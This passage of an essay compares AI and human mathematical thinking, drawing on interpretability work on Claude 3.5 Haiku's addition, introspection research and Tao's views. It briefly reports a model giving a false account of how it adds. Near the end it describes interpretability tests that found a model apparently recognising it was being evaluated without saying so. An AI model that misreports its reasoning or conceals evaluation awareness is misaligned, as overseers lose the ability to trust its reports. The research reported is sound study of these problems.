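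Researchers tested the last-digit path on a list of academic references. The model had to predict the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active, although the text contained no plus sign. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6. The model therefore uses this feature for addition in different contexts, rather than to recall the answer to one question.

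The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. Even in those cases, they think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly and doesn't explain how the original chooses which earlier words to draw on. The study is therefore good evidence that the two paths exist, but weaker evidence that nothing else contributes to the answer. It also doesn't show that the much larger models of 2026 add in the same way.

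### Who gave the model its steps

The model adds by combining a rough total with a last digit. Nobody at Anthropic wrote that rule, and the company's researchers had to discover it afterwards, so the model's arithmetic is not just a matter of executing steps it was given. The model describes the steps for addition found in textbooks, but it doesn't follow them.

The same is true of the chip that runs the model. The chip carries out a program that people wrote to multiply and add enormous quantities of numbers.

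Both statements can be right because they describe different levels. In *Vision* (1982), the British neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The *computational* level covers what the system works out and why, the *algorithmic* level covers the procedure it uses, and the *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. One of Marr's examples was a cash register, which adds up prices whichever way it represents numbers and whatever its parts are made of. Here is the same analysis for 36 + 59, with a row for where the procedure came from:

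| | Pocket calculator | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Child with pencil and paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it works out | The sum | The sum | The sum |
| Procedure | Add digit by digit and carry | Combine a rough total with a last digit | Add digit by digit and carry |
| Source of the procedure | Engineers | Training | A teacher |
| Physical parts | Transistors | Transistors | Brain, hand, pencil and paper |

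The model has the same sort of parts as the calculator, but the calculator's procedure is closer to the child's.

The chip's multiplications carry out the procedure for addition that the model learned in training. They help explain why a data centre uses so much electricity, but they explain little about why the answer is 95 and not 94, because the chip performs the same kinds of operation when the model gets a sum wrong. The *Polymer* experiment changed the answer by changing one part of the learned procedure, without changing the program for multiplying numbers.

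This is a good reason to look at the learned procedure when asking whether anyone told the model how to add. By that standard, the model is more than a mere computer even when it only adds two-digit numbers, although a calculator that gives the same answer is not. Few people would call the model intelligent for this. A system can therefore go beyond the steps people gave it without doing anything like the proofs of 2026, so the argument about mere computers establishes less than it seems to.

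### People who misreport their reasons

Klowden and Tao suggest that people can still point to the ability to explain and defend the process behind a proof or an artwork as a marker of "fundamental" understanding, though they wonder whether future systems will also pass that test. People often fail it themselves, so the model's false account of carrying the 1 may not show that it lacks something people have.

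The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

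Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an experiment closer to mathematics. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution to find was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Most said the idea had just come to them or credited some other source. A psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Even when Maier pressed them, slightly under a third mentioned his hint.

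Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour, so they guess from common ideas about what causes such behaviour. Their evidence was that outsiders who had only read about a situation tended to give the same explanations as the people who had been in it. The model's explanation about carrying has a similar origin, since it repeats what people usually say about sums.

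Nisbett and Wilson had deliberately looked for cases in which people would miss the real cause, and they did not think self-reports were always wrong. In 1980 K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who had helped create the Logic Theorist, argued that people can accurately report the steps they are attending to if they think aloud while they work. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper really does carry the 1 and can say so. People therefore have an advantage over Claude 3.5 Haiku in describing deliberate calculation, but much less of one in explaining where an idea came from, which matters most for creativity.

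A common reason for denying that people are machines is that thinking doesn't feel mechanical. These experiments weaken that reason by showing that a process can affect what we think without our noticing. They don't show that the process is mechanical, since an immaterial mind could also be wrong about its own reasons.

### Mathematicians in a scanner

For *Origins of the Brain Networks for Advanced Mathematics in Expert Mathematicians* (2016), Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics of equal standing who had no training in advanced mathematics. The scanner tracked changes in blood oxygen, which indicate where the brain is more active. Participants listened to statements about algebra, analysis, geometry and topology, and to others on non-mathematical subjects such as history. After each statement, they had four seconds to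 think before judging it true, false or meaningless.

In the mathematicians, all four kinds of mathematics activated much the same regions on both sides of the brain. These regions lay mostly outside the areas that handle language, but overlapped with areas that respond to numbers and formulas in people without mathematical training. Amalric and Dehaene concluded that advanced mathematics builds on brain systems for number and space more than on those for language.

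Although language models learn their mathematics largely from text, they don't necessarily do all their processing in words. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small", the central part of the computation uses the same features in English, French and Chinese.

The scans link advanced mathematical thought to activity in particular parts of the brain, which supports the claim that people are machines in the physical sense. They provide little evidence about the computational sense. Each small volume a scanner measures contains many thousands of neurons, so the results show where something happens but not what procedure the brain uses. Nobody can replace one intermediate idea in a mathematician's head and predict the new answer, as researchers did with Texas and California in a language model. Deciding in four seconds whether a statement is true is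 also very different from finding a proof.

### Tao's "general cleverness"

In a December 2025 social media post, Terence Tao proposed a distinction based on how AI gets its results. Tao doubted that genuine artificial general intelligence was within reach of current tools, but thought that "artificial general cleverness", the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by "somewhat ad hoc means", was becoming a reality. These means may involve chance or brute force, be unreliable or impossible to interpret, or turn out to be tricks from the training data. Tao compared the result to a magic trick that loses its wonder once one knows how it works, much as Turing thought people stop seeing intelligence once they see the causes. Tao wrote that cleverness and intelligence are much more separate in AI than in people, where they tend to go together.

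Tao's view of what models can do has since changed a great deal. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao wrote that resolving deep conjectures was still beyond a fully autonomous AI. They expected AI to help mathematicians do it soon, but said they would still hesitate to call such help genuinely intelligent thought. OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture two months later. By September, 25 Fields medallists had stated in a declaration that language models can "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics" (Tao 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*).

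Tao's criticism of how models work has changed less. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, he set aside the question of capability and asked what mathematicians value. His essay based on that lecture, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), calls generative AI "inherently ungrounded" because it aims for output that looks satisfactory rather than output that is. He told the congress that the old habit of letting results speak for themselves had worked "until we figured out a way to automate outcomes without process", according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*. In October he worried that AI can produce answers "without any understanding of where the answers come from", as Green reports in *Meet the ‘Mozart of maths’*. He does not seem to have returned to the contrast between cleverness and intelligence.

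Much of Tao's description of cleverness also fits people. Mathematicians follow hunches and borrow tricks from teachers and papers. Klowden and Tao note that minor and major mistakes are common in the mathematical literature, and that people often accept plausible arguments with minimal checking. Someone adding 36 and 59 in their head might add 60 and take away 1, which is no less ad hoc than the model's method. It isn't surprising that only the model's trick seems disappointing, since we know how it works but not how a mathematician's does.

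A model can also work out part of its output in advance. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were often active before it began the second line, and they influenced how it wrote that line. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they investigated.

Tao's criticism that models are ungrounded is stronger. Klowden and Tao point out that mathematicians benefit from visual and bodily intuition and familiarity with the physical world. This fits Amalric and Dehaene's finding that mathematical thinking overlaps with brain systems for number and space. A proof checker gives a model a different kind of grounding, but only about whether a proof is correct.

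Tao's claim that AI can have cleverness without intelligence also has some merit. Klowden and Tao describe models that solve very hard problems but also make mistakes such as asserting that all odd numbers are prime. We can safely assume that a person who has proved a difficult new theorem knows 9 isn't prime. A model's success at a hard task has been weaker evidence that it can do an easy one. This difference is real, but it concerns how abilities go together, not whether the methods behind them are ad hoc. It also matters less as such mistakes become rarer.

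### Looking inside larger models

Most research on AI mathematics in 2026 has measured results rather than examined how models prove new theorems. For example, Tao reports that the second batch of First Proof gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems, and that expert referees passed at least one system's solution to seven of them. Nobody seems to have traced how a model finds such a proof the way Lindsey and colleagues traced how one adds two numbers. Hadari and Koberda propose studying models' mathematical behaviour through experiments, including building artificial communities that develop mathematics under different conditions.

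A complete account of a model's mechanisms has also proved difficult, and hope of one has receded. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

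Models' written reasoning is becoming less useful as a substitute for examining what happens inside them. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Even an unedited record of a model's notes on a proof might therefore leave out important steps.

A newer method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The reconstruction gets worse if the description leaves out too much. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being evaluated but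 hadn't mentioned it. The method is more informative than asking the model, but its training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers still had to confirm their findings by other means.

Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding models in detail. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field gave up on reading individual neurons too early. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 per cent of the neuron responses examined had one main job, and only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job. Even if the hypothesis is right, researchers would still need to work out how the neurons together produce a proof.
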